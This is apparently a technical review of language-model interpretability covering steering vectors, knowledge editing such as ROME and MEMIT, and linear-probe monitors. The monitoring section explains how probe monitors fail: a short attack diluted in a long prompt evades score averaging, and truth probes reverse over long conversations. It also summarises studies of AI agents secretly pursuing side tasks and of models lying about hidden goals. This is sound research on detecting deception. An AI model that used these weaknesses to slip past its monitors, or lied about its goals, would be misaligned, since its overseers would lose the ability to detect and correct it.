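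*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured the strength of several predictors of steerability in six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, using 38 datasets. One predictor, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the squared length of s divided by the total variance within the two groups. Another, manifold capacity, measures how easily the groups can be separated after projecting them onto a few random dimensions. A third, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy.

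| Predictor | Correlation with steerability, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 |

The correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets. In a simulation using artificial hidden states with a known direction for the behaviour, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well s recovered that direction. This suggests that steering fails when averaging misses the right direction. But the simulation assumes that a right direction exists, so it can't show whether real behaviours have one.

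### A straight line across a circle

On a curve, the right steering direction depends on the starting point. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), the midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22). This midpoint is not near any day. It is only about 0.22 from the circle's centre, and the closest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each about 0.81 away, nearly the distance between neighbouring days (0.87). The problem is much smaller for neighbouring days, since the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre.

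The full vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). It works when we start from Monday, but it doesn't represent "three days later" in general. Adding it to Friday gives (−2.80, 0), which is far outside the circle and equally close to Thursday and Friday, when the answer should be Monday. Adding twice the vector to Monday gives (−2.80, 0.87), which is still closest to Thursday, although six days after Monday is Sunday.

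### Following the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved paths through the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer-28 hidden states of all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through these averages in 64 dimensions. They then replaced the hidden state with each of 50 points in turn, following either this curve or the straight line between the same two endpoints.

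Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent values. Near the middle, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single value.

The researchers also fitted a curve through the model's normal output probabilities, and measured how far the outputs strayed from it during steering. Lower scores are better:

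| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Curved | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |

They also worked in the opposite direction, searching for hidden states that would make the outputs follow the output curve. For weekdays, the path they found matched the curve through the hidden states with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker (0.47 against 0.24). This is useful evidence because the outputs guided the search, not the curve through the hidden states.

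However, the straight and curved paths end at the same point, so the curve doesn't help someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday. It helps with the values in between, but points between neighbouring values are useful only if they correspond to meaningful states of the model, which is doubtful for weekdays if the model represents each day as a separate state. Wurgaft and colleagues also needed labelled examples of every value, and had to specify their order and whether they form a loop.

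### Moving an average without changing the spread

Steering along a straight line can also change something unintentionally. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the hidden states formed a curve.

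They then took states from lists with an average of 300 and added part of the vector from these states to those for an average of 700. When the predictions centred on 500, their spread was much too large. Moving along the fitted curve instead kept the spread close to 100. For comparison, an equal mixture of the two original distributions also has an average of 500, but its standard deviation is √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

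Such wide predictions also occur without steering. When a list switched from numbers around 300 to numbers around 700, the model's predictions shifted quickly but stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. The straight vector may therefore have moved the model into a state that normally represents uncertainty about the average.

Linear probes could still read the average, although, as with the weekday circle, no single direction worked for the whole range. With a separate direction for each of nine values, the probes identified the correct value with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues note that they tested only numerical sequences and that such continuous scales are harder to find in ordinary language.

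### Curveball steering

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require knowing the curve's shape. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which finds the main directions of variation after adding squares and products of the original coordinates. A straight line in this larger space can correspond to a curve in activation space.

The larger space would have far too many coordinates to write out, so the method uses a kernel, a formula that gives dot products in that space directly. For single numbers x and y, for example,

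(xy + 1)² = x²y² + 2xy + 1.

The right-hand side is the dot product of (x², √2x, 1) and (y², √2y, 1), so computing the left-hand side accounts for the squares without listing them.

To steer, the method projects the hidden state onto a few kernel components and adds the direction from the average of the undesired examples to the average of the desired ones. It then converts the result approximately back into a hidden state and restores the part of the original state that the projection left out. The size and direction of the resulting change depend on the starting state.

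For each behaviour, the table shows the largest percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches it. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction.

| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
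| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

Curveball's results for tone were worse. In Llama, a straight vector raised a judge's score for humour by 54.9 points out of 100 and for rudeness by 85.7, while Curveball raised them by only 28.2 and 26.1. In Phi, Curveball did better than the straight vector on rudeness and sadness, worse on humour and equally well on excitement. The comparison also depends on the steering strengths used, because one unit of λ doesn't mean the same thing in the two spaces. The very small effects of straight vectors in Phi may partly reflect steering that was too weak.

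Raval and colleagues found the clearest evidence that curvature matters in artificial data, where they placed two groups of points on spheres of different sizes. The straight vector and Curveball did about equally well on gently curved spheres, but on strongly curved ones the straight vector pushed points far off the surface while Curveball remained stable. Curveball needs examples labelled by whether they show the behaviour, but it doesn't need information about order or loops. The researchers generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per trait. The conversions also add computation for every token the model writes.

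### Riemannian steering

Most directions in activation space hardly affect the output, but ordinary distance weights them all equally. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, instead measure a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. The name comes from Riemannian geometry, where the length of a step can depend on where it starts.

One method trains a small encoder network so that the distance between two encoded states matches the distance between the model's outputs for them. If J is the encoder's Jacobian at a state, a small step v has length ‖Jv‖, plus a small penalty that applies in every direction. For example, if J is the single row (3, 0), the step (1, 0) has length 3 and the step (0, 1) has length 0 before the penalty. An optimiser then adjusts the points between the start and the target to make the path as short as possible. If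 J is the identity matrix at every state, the shortest path is a straight line.

This method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, and about 1,000 example prompts for each task. It doesn't need labels for the prompts, an order for the answers, or a choice between a line and a loop. Oozeer and colleagues tested it on the same four tasks as Wurgaft and colleagues, in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns of numbers show how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones. The last two show the probability of the target answer at the end of the path. That probability was the same for the straight path and the fitted curve.

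| Task | Straight | Fitted curve | Riemannian | Target, straight or fitted curve | Target, Riemannian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 5% | 20% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 13% | 47% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6% | 7% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 14% | 79% |

The new method was always best at reaching the target, but its outputs along the way were more natural only for weekdays and months. For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of each step by differentiating through the model's last layers. This took about three minutes per pair of days instead of 30 seconds and produced almost identical paths, so the encoder was accurate for weekdays. They haven't checked its accuracy on the tasks with more answers.

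The comparison is also unequal, as they acknowledge. The straight path and the fitted curve changed only 64 dimensions of the hidden state, while the Riemannian method replaced all 4,096. Encoders restricted to the same 64 dimensions did no better than a straight vector. Much of the advantage may therefore come from replacing the whole state. A straight path through all 4,096 dimensions would test this, but they did not include one.

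In their results, following the fitted curve also worked no better than following a straight line on weekdays or months. Neither path steered the model well, though. At the end of the weekday paths, the target day was the most likely next token for only 29% of pairs. The result therefore doesn't refute the earlier finding that following the curve works better, but that finding still needs an independent replication.

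### When a plain vector is enough

A plain steering vector is a reasonable choice for moving a model between two alternatives when the training differences mostly point in similar directions. It also needs far less data; Braun used only 250 pairs per vector. Developers can measure how well the directions agree before steering, then count how many prompts in a separate test set shift the wrong way.

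Plain vectors also work well when the model's next-word prediction already reflects the concept at the layer where they are added. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the unembedding step after each layer and recorded how often the correct word ranked first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best layer's score predicted how much a plain vector could raise the probability of a chosen answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For continents, the correct word ranked first in about 70% of prompts, and steering raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts about odd and even numbers, the score was below 5% and steering typically had almost no effect.

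The prediction worked only when the concepts had similar prompts and the same number of answers. Across more varied tasks, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The experiments also measured the probability of a single word, which is a much simpler target than honesty or power-seeking.

The best layer for steering differed between concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, vectors for facts had no effect at the middle layer and worked only near the final layer. In a small Llama chat model, a vector for refusal worked at the middle layer, where states for refused and answered requests were almost completely separable.

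Billa attributes the failures on facts to non-linear encoding, because a small neural network could decode the answers from the middle layers when the unembedding step could not. But a trained linear map might have decoded them too. The affine maps of Hernandez and colleagues recovered many facts from middle layers where applying the unembedding step directly did much worse. So a plain vector may fail at a layer even if the information there is already linearly readable, because the later layers have not yet turned it into a prediction.

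## When do monitors built on linear probes fail?

A monitor checks a model while people are using it and raises an alarm when a conversation looks harmful or deceptive. Unlike a steering vector, a probe leaves the hidden states unchanged, so a poor direction can't damage the model's answers. But the probe can miss conversations it should flag, or raise so many false alarms that nobody can act on them.

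Linear probes are attractive as monitors because they read hidden states the model has already computed, so they add little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimated that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter model reading the same text would need about eight billion per token.

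### From a probe to an alarm

To build a monitor, developers collect examples of what it should and shouldn't flag, fit a probe to the hidden states at one or more layers, and choose a threshold score above which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but produces more false alarms.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can be too high. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It then raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

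*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind set the threshold for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team minimised a weighted average of several error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. False alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity counted least, because flagging a few of those seemed acceptable.

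Many studies instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The AUROC covers every threshold, but a monitor can use only the strictest ones. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of the runs with such statements when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when it allowed 1%. Even a 1% false alarm rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless runs with 50 turns, if errors were independent.

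### A short attack in a long prompt

A probe gives every token a score, so a monitor needs a way to combine the scores. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways to do this on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes in this table only on shorter prompts and tested them on long ones, which typically contained hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The last row is for the same model used as an ordinary text classifier.

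| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
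| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Averaging a probe's scores across a long prompt hides a short attack. If 1,000 tokens score 5 and the other 899,000 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this but gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, the false-alarm rate would be 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

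A linear probe caught 98% of the attacks once the monitor used the highest moving average, so these misses don't show that the attacks were hard to read linearly. The non-linear attention probe missed most of them when it averaged over the whole prompt.

Other failures involve the direction itself. The feature may not be linearly recoverable, or a direction that works in one context may not work in another. The probe may also have learned something that only correlated with the feature in its training data.

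### Checking a model's answers against its own hidden states

The attribute lens of Hernandez and colleagues is the best case for monitoring relations. It applies a relation's LRE and then the unembedding step to a hidden state, which shows the object the state contains. A monitor could use it to flag statements that contradict what the model has stored.

Hernandez and colleagues tested this lens on GPT-J with 11,891 prompts that baited the model by stating a falsehood twice. The lens recovered the true object in 54% of cases, compared with 2% for the model's own top answer. In a second set of the same size, which stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly, the figures were 63% and 3%. The model's output still partly revealed the truth, because the true object was among its top three answers in 41% of cases in the first set and 25% in the second, compared with 71% and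 78% for the lens.

The experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because every prompt was a bait. Faithfulness allows a rough estimate, since Hernandez and colleagues measured it on facts the model answered correctly. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the lens and the model disagreed would flag about 12% of correct answers about capitals, where faithfulness is 88%, and about 94% of those about chief executives. The lens can therefore work only for relations with a good LRE, and even for capitals it would need a second check. The monitor also has to identify which relation a sentence expresses. And because a linear map gives an object even for an invented subject, a disagreement doesn't always mean that the model encodes a better answer than the one it gave.

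### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a probe can be reliable at the start of a conversation and wrong by the end. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, then fitted a linear probe to separate the hidden states of factual answers from those of non-factual ones.

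The measure is the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's score, summed over all questions. If the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual answer scores −1, the question contributes 3. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 1.5, the question contributes −2.5. When the total is negative, the probe scores false answers as more factual than true ones on average.

The total became negative after a short game in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and two questions were given reversed answers. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way, as did both directions in Qwen3 14B. These probes might have been detecting which answer the situation called for. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so the new probe had to distinguish true from false answers in both settings.

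The new probe still reversed in longer conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious and one about chakras in which the model ended up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, though it still mostly ranked true answers to basic science questions above false ones. A developer who checked the probe only with science questions could therefore miss the reversal.

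Gemma's own answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions and from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions. The hidden states changed in much the same way whether Gemma had written its side of the consciousness conversation or the researchers had pasted in a script. In a script where two copies of a model argued about consciousness, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects. Lampinen and colleagues think the direction follows the role the model is playing and doesn't reflect a change in its knowledge. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the four-billion-parameter one showed little change.

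Truth directions found by contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels, often did worse than chance after a long conversation, even on the science questions. The effect of steering could also reverse. A vector that pushed Gemma towards "yes" on chakra questions at the start pushed it towards "no" after the conversation, although the consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal.

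The study covers only a few conversations, some of them deliberately extreme, so it doesn't show how often probes reverse in ordinary use. It also doesn't establish whether another direction still separates true from false answers after the conversation.

### Reading the wrong feature

A probe's predictions can also reverse because the probe never tracked the intended feature. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an extreme case. When all the training examples followed one rule, the truth label matched a simpler feature, which of two slots was larger. After the rule flipped, the probe scored 0.000 at two layers, getting every case backwards.

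von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such correlates in eight linear probes from earlier work. They had three models answer questions as personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, which removed any clue from the prompt itself.

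The researchers then built three tests in which the false answer had a property that usually goes with truth. In one it was the more likely continuation, in another it agreed with the persona's belief, and in the third it followed an instruction. For example, when a prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the false answer "[11]" followed the instruction and the true answer "(13)" did not. Every earlier probe failed at least one test.

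A new linear probe passed all three tests. It was trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. Truth was therefore linearly readable in these tests, and the earlier probes had failed because of their training data. However, von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe after seeing how the others failed, so a correlate they didn't test could still mislead it.

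Good average scores can hide the same problem. The lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.94 on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. It was almost perfect on lies that the prompt requested but could barely detect spontaneous ones, which matter more for monitoring. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject recognised lies about other subjects perfectly, but the lies shared a template, and the probe may have learned to recognise the template instead.

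Probes can work better on new data when they use only part of the hidden state. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that deception probes in Llama-3.1-8B gave large weights to superficial features of their training data. When the probes used only a few well-chosen principal components, they did nearly as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Choosing the components is harder without labels for the new data. When a language model chose them by judging examples of what each component responds to, it closed 78% of the gap on a test about insider trading but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance.

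### One direction for truth, or many?

Probes for truth often fail to transfer between tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only when their directions were aligned. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) used a direction fitted on science questions to choose answers in other tests. This raised accuracy on biology questions by about 20 percentage points in two models, but lowered accuracy on sentence completion by 11 to 27 points in all three models tested. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that even an instruction to judge correctness can change the truth direction.

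Models may still have a general truth direction despite these failures, because a probe trained on one task may not find it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four types. But the probes were close to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. They did equally badly when the prompt asked for lies, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

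One probe trained on all these kinds of data together did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed. The probe might still miss a kind of lie that was not in its training data.

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well one probe would transfer to another's data, but only after changing how they compared directions. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂, they used

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂)),

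where Σ is the covariance of the test data's hidden states. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the new measure is 0.998. The probes give almost the same readings because the states hardly vary in the dimension where the weights differ. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It can't certify a monitor for an unfamiliar kind of lie, though, because it needs a probe already trained on that kind.

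Training after pretraining also changes the directions. Probes for the other types of truth detected agreement with users better in the original 70-billion-parameter model (0.74) than in the chat version (0.62). A developer therefore can't assume a probe will keep working after further training.

More varied data seems to help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model says something it should know is false. They tested the probes on AI agents secretly pursuing a side task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In one test environment, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's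 actions without seeing its reasoning. The probes' performance improved with more training data and more flexible probes.

### Do non-linear probes do better?

A linear probe can't multiply two features, so it may miss harm that depends on a combination. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear score with squares and higher powers of other linear readings of the hidden state z:

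w₀ + w · z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ · z)² + …

The additional terms capture combinations because the square of a sum such as a + b includes the product 2ab. The monitor can stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and compute the additional terms only for uncertain cases.

The gains were small overall. On a test of harmful prompts, the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, rose from 88.03 to 88.86 in Gemma 3 27B, from 86.70 to 88.05 in gpt-oss-20b, and by 0.04 in a Qwen3 model. In some models, accuracy on particular categories of harm improved by up to 10%.

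Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found larger gains when they trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. They trained all the probes on TriviaQA only. The table compares the AUROC of small neural networks (MLPs) with that of the best linear probe for each test.

| Model | TriviaQA, linear | TriviaQA, MLP | HaluEval, linear | HaluEval, MLP | PopQA, linear | PopQA, MLP |
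|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

However, their task setup favours non-linear probes. They added "True" or "False" after each answer, and the probe had to tell whether this word was right. As with the colours of the Othello discs, this label depends on a product of two features, which no weighted sum can reproduce. The design stops a probe from relying on the length or style of an answer, but the linear probes' lower scores therefore don't show that correctness itself is encoded non-linearly.

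Linear probes can do very well with a more direct label. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for regularised logistic regression. Using only the difference between the two groups' averages gave 0.834, and removing that direction reduced the score to chance.

A fair comparison of monitors would hold the false-alarm rate fixed. Three of Kramár and colleagues' probes nearly meet this condition, since each flagged between 1.0% and 1.1% of ordinary short prompts. The two linear probes missed 13.7% and 11.4% of short attacks, and the non-linear one missed 9.5%. But the non-linear probe also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, so similar false-alarm rates on one kind of traffic are weak evidence of similar rates on another.

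Cunningham and colleagues set their monitors to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the harmful attempts in their test set succeeded against a linear probe that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe did better than a classifier based on a small language model and almost as well as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse when it read fewer layers. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, even though the overall refusal rates matched.

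### A reliable signal

Defenders of linear monitors can reply that a monitor needs only a reliable signal. If one direction identifies harmful requests well enough, the monitor can work even if the model also encodes harm in other ways or doesn't use that direction. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction was good at detecting truth, but steering along it made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers.

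Anthropic guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a linear probe that scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used roughly a fortieth of the compute needed to check everything with an earlier language-model classifier. The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch attacks that the probe misses, because they never reach it.

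Google DeepMind has also deployed probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rechecked about 8% of requests, gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

The reply is more convincing for harmful requests than for lies. People can usually label a request from its text, so developers can test a monitor on the kinds of traffic they expect. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model takes to be true. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having one particular goal, which was a lie for the model that had it and true for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the text did not show which denials were lies, but a non-linear probe separated them from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of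 the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%. That false-alarm rate would be acceptable for a first stage that passes cases on for a second check, but it is 60 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's whole system flagged for refusal.

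## Why do edited facts fail to carry over to related facts?

Knowledge editing permanently changes a fact in a model's weights, whereas the hidden-state edits that Hernandez and colleagues computed from an LRE last for a single run. After an edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the model should also place the tower in France and be able to name it when asked about landmarks in Paris. Editing methods reliably change the target fact but often fail on consequences like these.

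### One fact in a linear memory

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a procedure called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, which usually stopped the model from predicting the right answer, then restored one original hidden state at a time and measured how far the answer's probability recovered. The noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs contributed much more than attention did.

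ROME therefore edits the output matrix W of one middle-layer MLP. It treats W as an associative memory, with Wk ≈ v for each subject's key k and value v. Let the columns of K be the stored keys and the columns of V their values. To store a new value v\* for the key k\*, ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that minimises

‖ŴK − V‖², subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

The key k\* is the MLP's internal state at the end of the subject's name, averaged over prompts with different random beginnings. To find v\*, ROME searches for an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris" without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".

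We can solve the problem exactly. The original W minimises the error without the constraint, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The requirement that Ŵk\* = v\* determines Λ. The change to W is "rank one", meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. Nobody knows the keys a model stored in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text.

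Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, W is the identity matrix, and the stored keys are (2, 0) for the Colosseum and (0, 1) for Big Ben. C then has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The Space Needle's key k\* is (1, 1), so W returns (1, 1), which stands for Seattle. We want it to return (1, 6), which stands for Paris. C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1) and its dot product with k\* is 1.25, so Λ = (0, 5) / 1.25 = (0, 4). The edit adds a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 4), and the new matrix returns (1, 6) for the Space Needle.

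The edit also changes the Colosseum's value from (2, 0) to (2, 2) and Big Ben's from (0, 1) to (0, 5). No other edit that meets the constraint has a smaller total squared error. The damage is this large only because the example has just two dimensions. In general, the output for any other key k changes by Λ times the dot product of C⁻¹k\* with k. If Paris has the key (4, −1), that dot product is zero, so the edit doesn't help the model name the Space Needle as a landmark in Paris.

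This example contains no non-linear step, yet the edit doesn't carry over to the reversed question. ROME's objective even discourages edits from carrying over, because it penalizes any change to a fact stored under another key, even when that fact should change too.

ROME did very well on the usual measures. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose facts should not change, it still gave the correct object the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

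### Thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated edits damage the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the combined squared error on old and new facts. With the new keys as the columns of K₁, and R for the differences between the desired values and the current ones, the change to the matrix is

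Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

In the example, this moves the Space Needle's value to about (1, 3.8) instead of (1, 6), as a compromise with the two stored facts. In practice, a constant sets how much weight the old facts get. MEMIT also divides the change among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J) so that no single matrix has to change much.

After 10,000 edits, GPT-J preferred the new object in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME applied one edit at a time. But MEMIT treats each direction of a fact separately. Changing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", which needs its own edit.

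### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what happens to related facts after an edit. They counted only successful edits, and only questions about related facts that the model could answer before the edit. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 XL after edits with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the edits. The examples are for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

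| What should hold after the edit | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is the new sibling's sibling | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts that go through the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Facts that go through the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

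The last row is the most surprising, because the edits damaged most of the facts that should have stayed the same. One possible reason is that the key in ROME's formula depends on the subject and not on the relation, so the new value affects the model's answer to every question about Prince. This can't be the whole explanation, since MEND doesn't use such a key and did no better.

Edits did carry over to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. They carried over to logical consequences much less often when the subject was well known. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update.

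Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On average across the three sets of edits, it scored 29 points higher than ROME in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Cohen and colleagues also examined samples of 200 wrong answers after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a non-answer such as "unknown" or a new wrong answer.

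### Newer measurements

All these results come from models released by 2023, but *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found the same gap. It used logical rules to generate questions whose answers follow from an edit, and editing methods did much worse on these questions than on the edited fact.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated Cohen and colleagues' tests with 100 edits to facts about popular subjects. It compared LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 with masked diffusion models, which don't have to generate text from left to right. The diffusion models scored within or above the range of the other two. The scores don't show which model handles ripple effects best, because they cover only the successful edits, and the number of those varied from 18 to 99.

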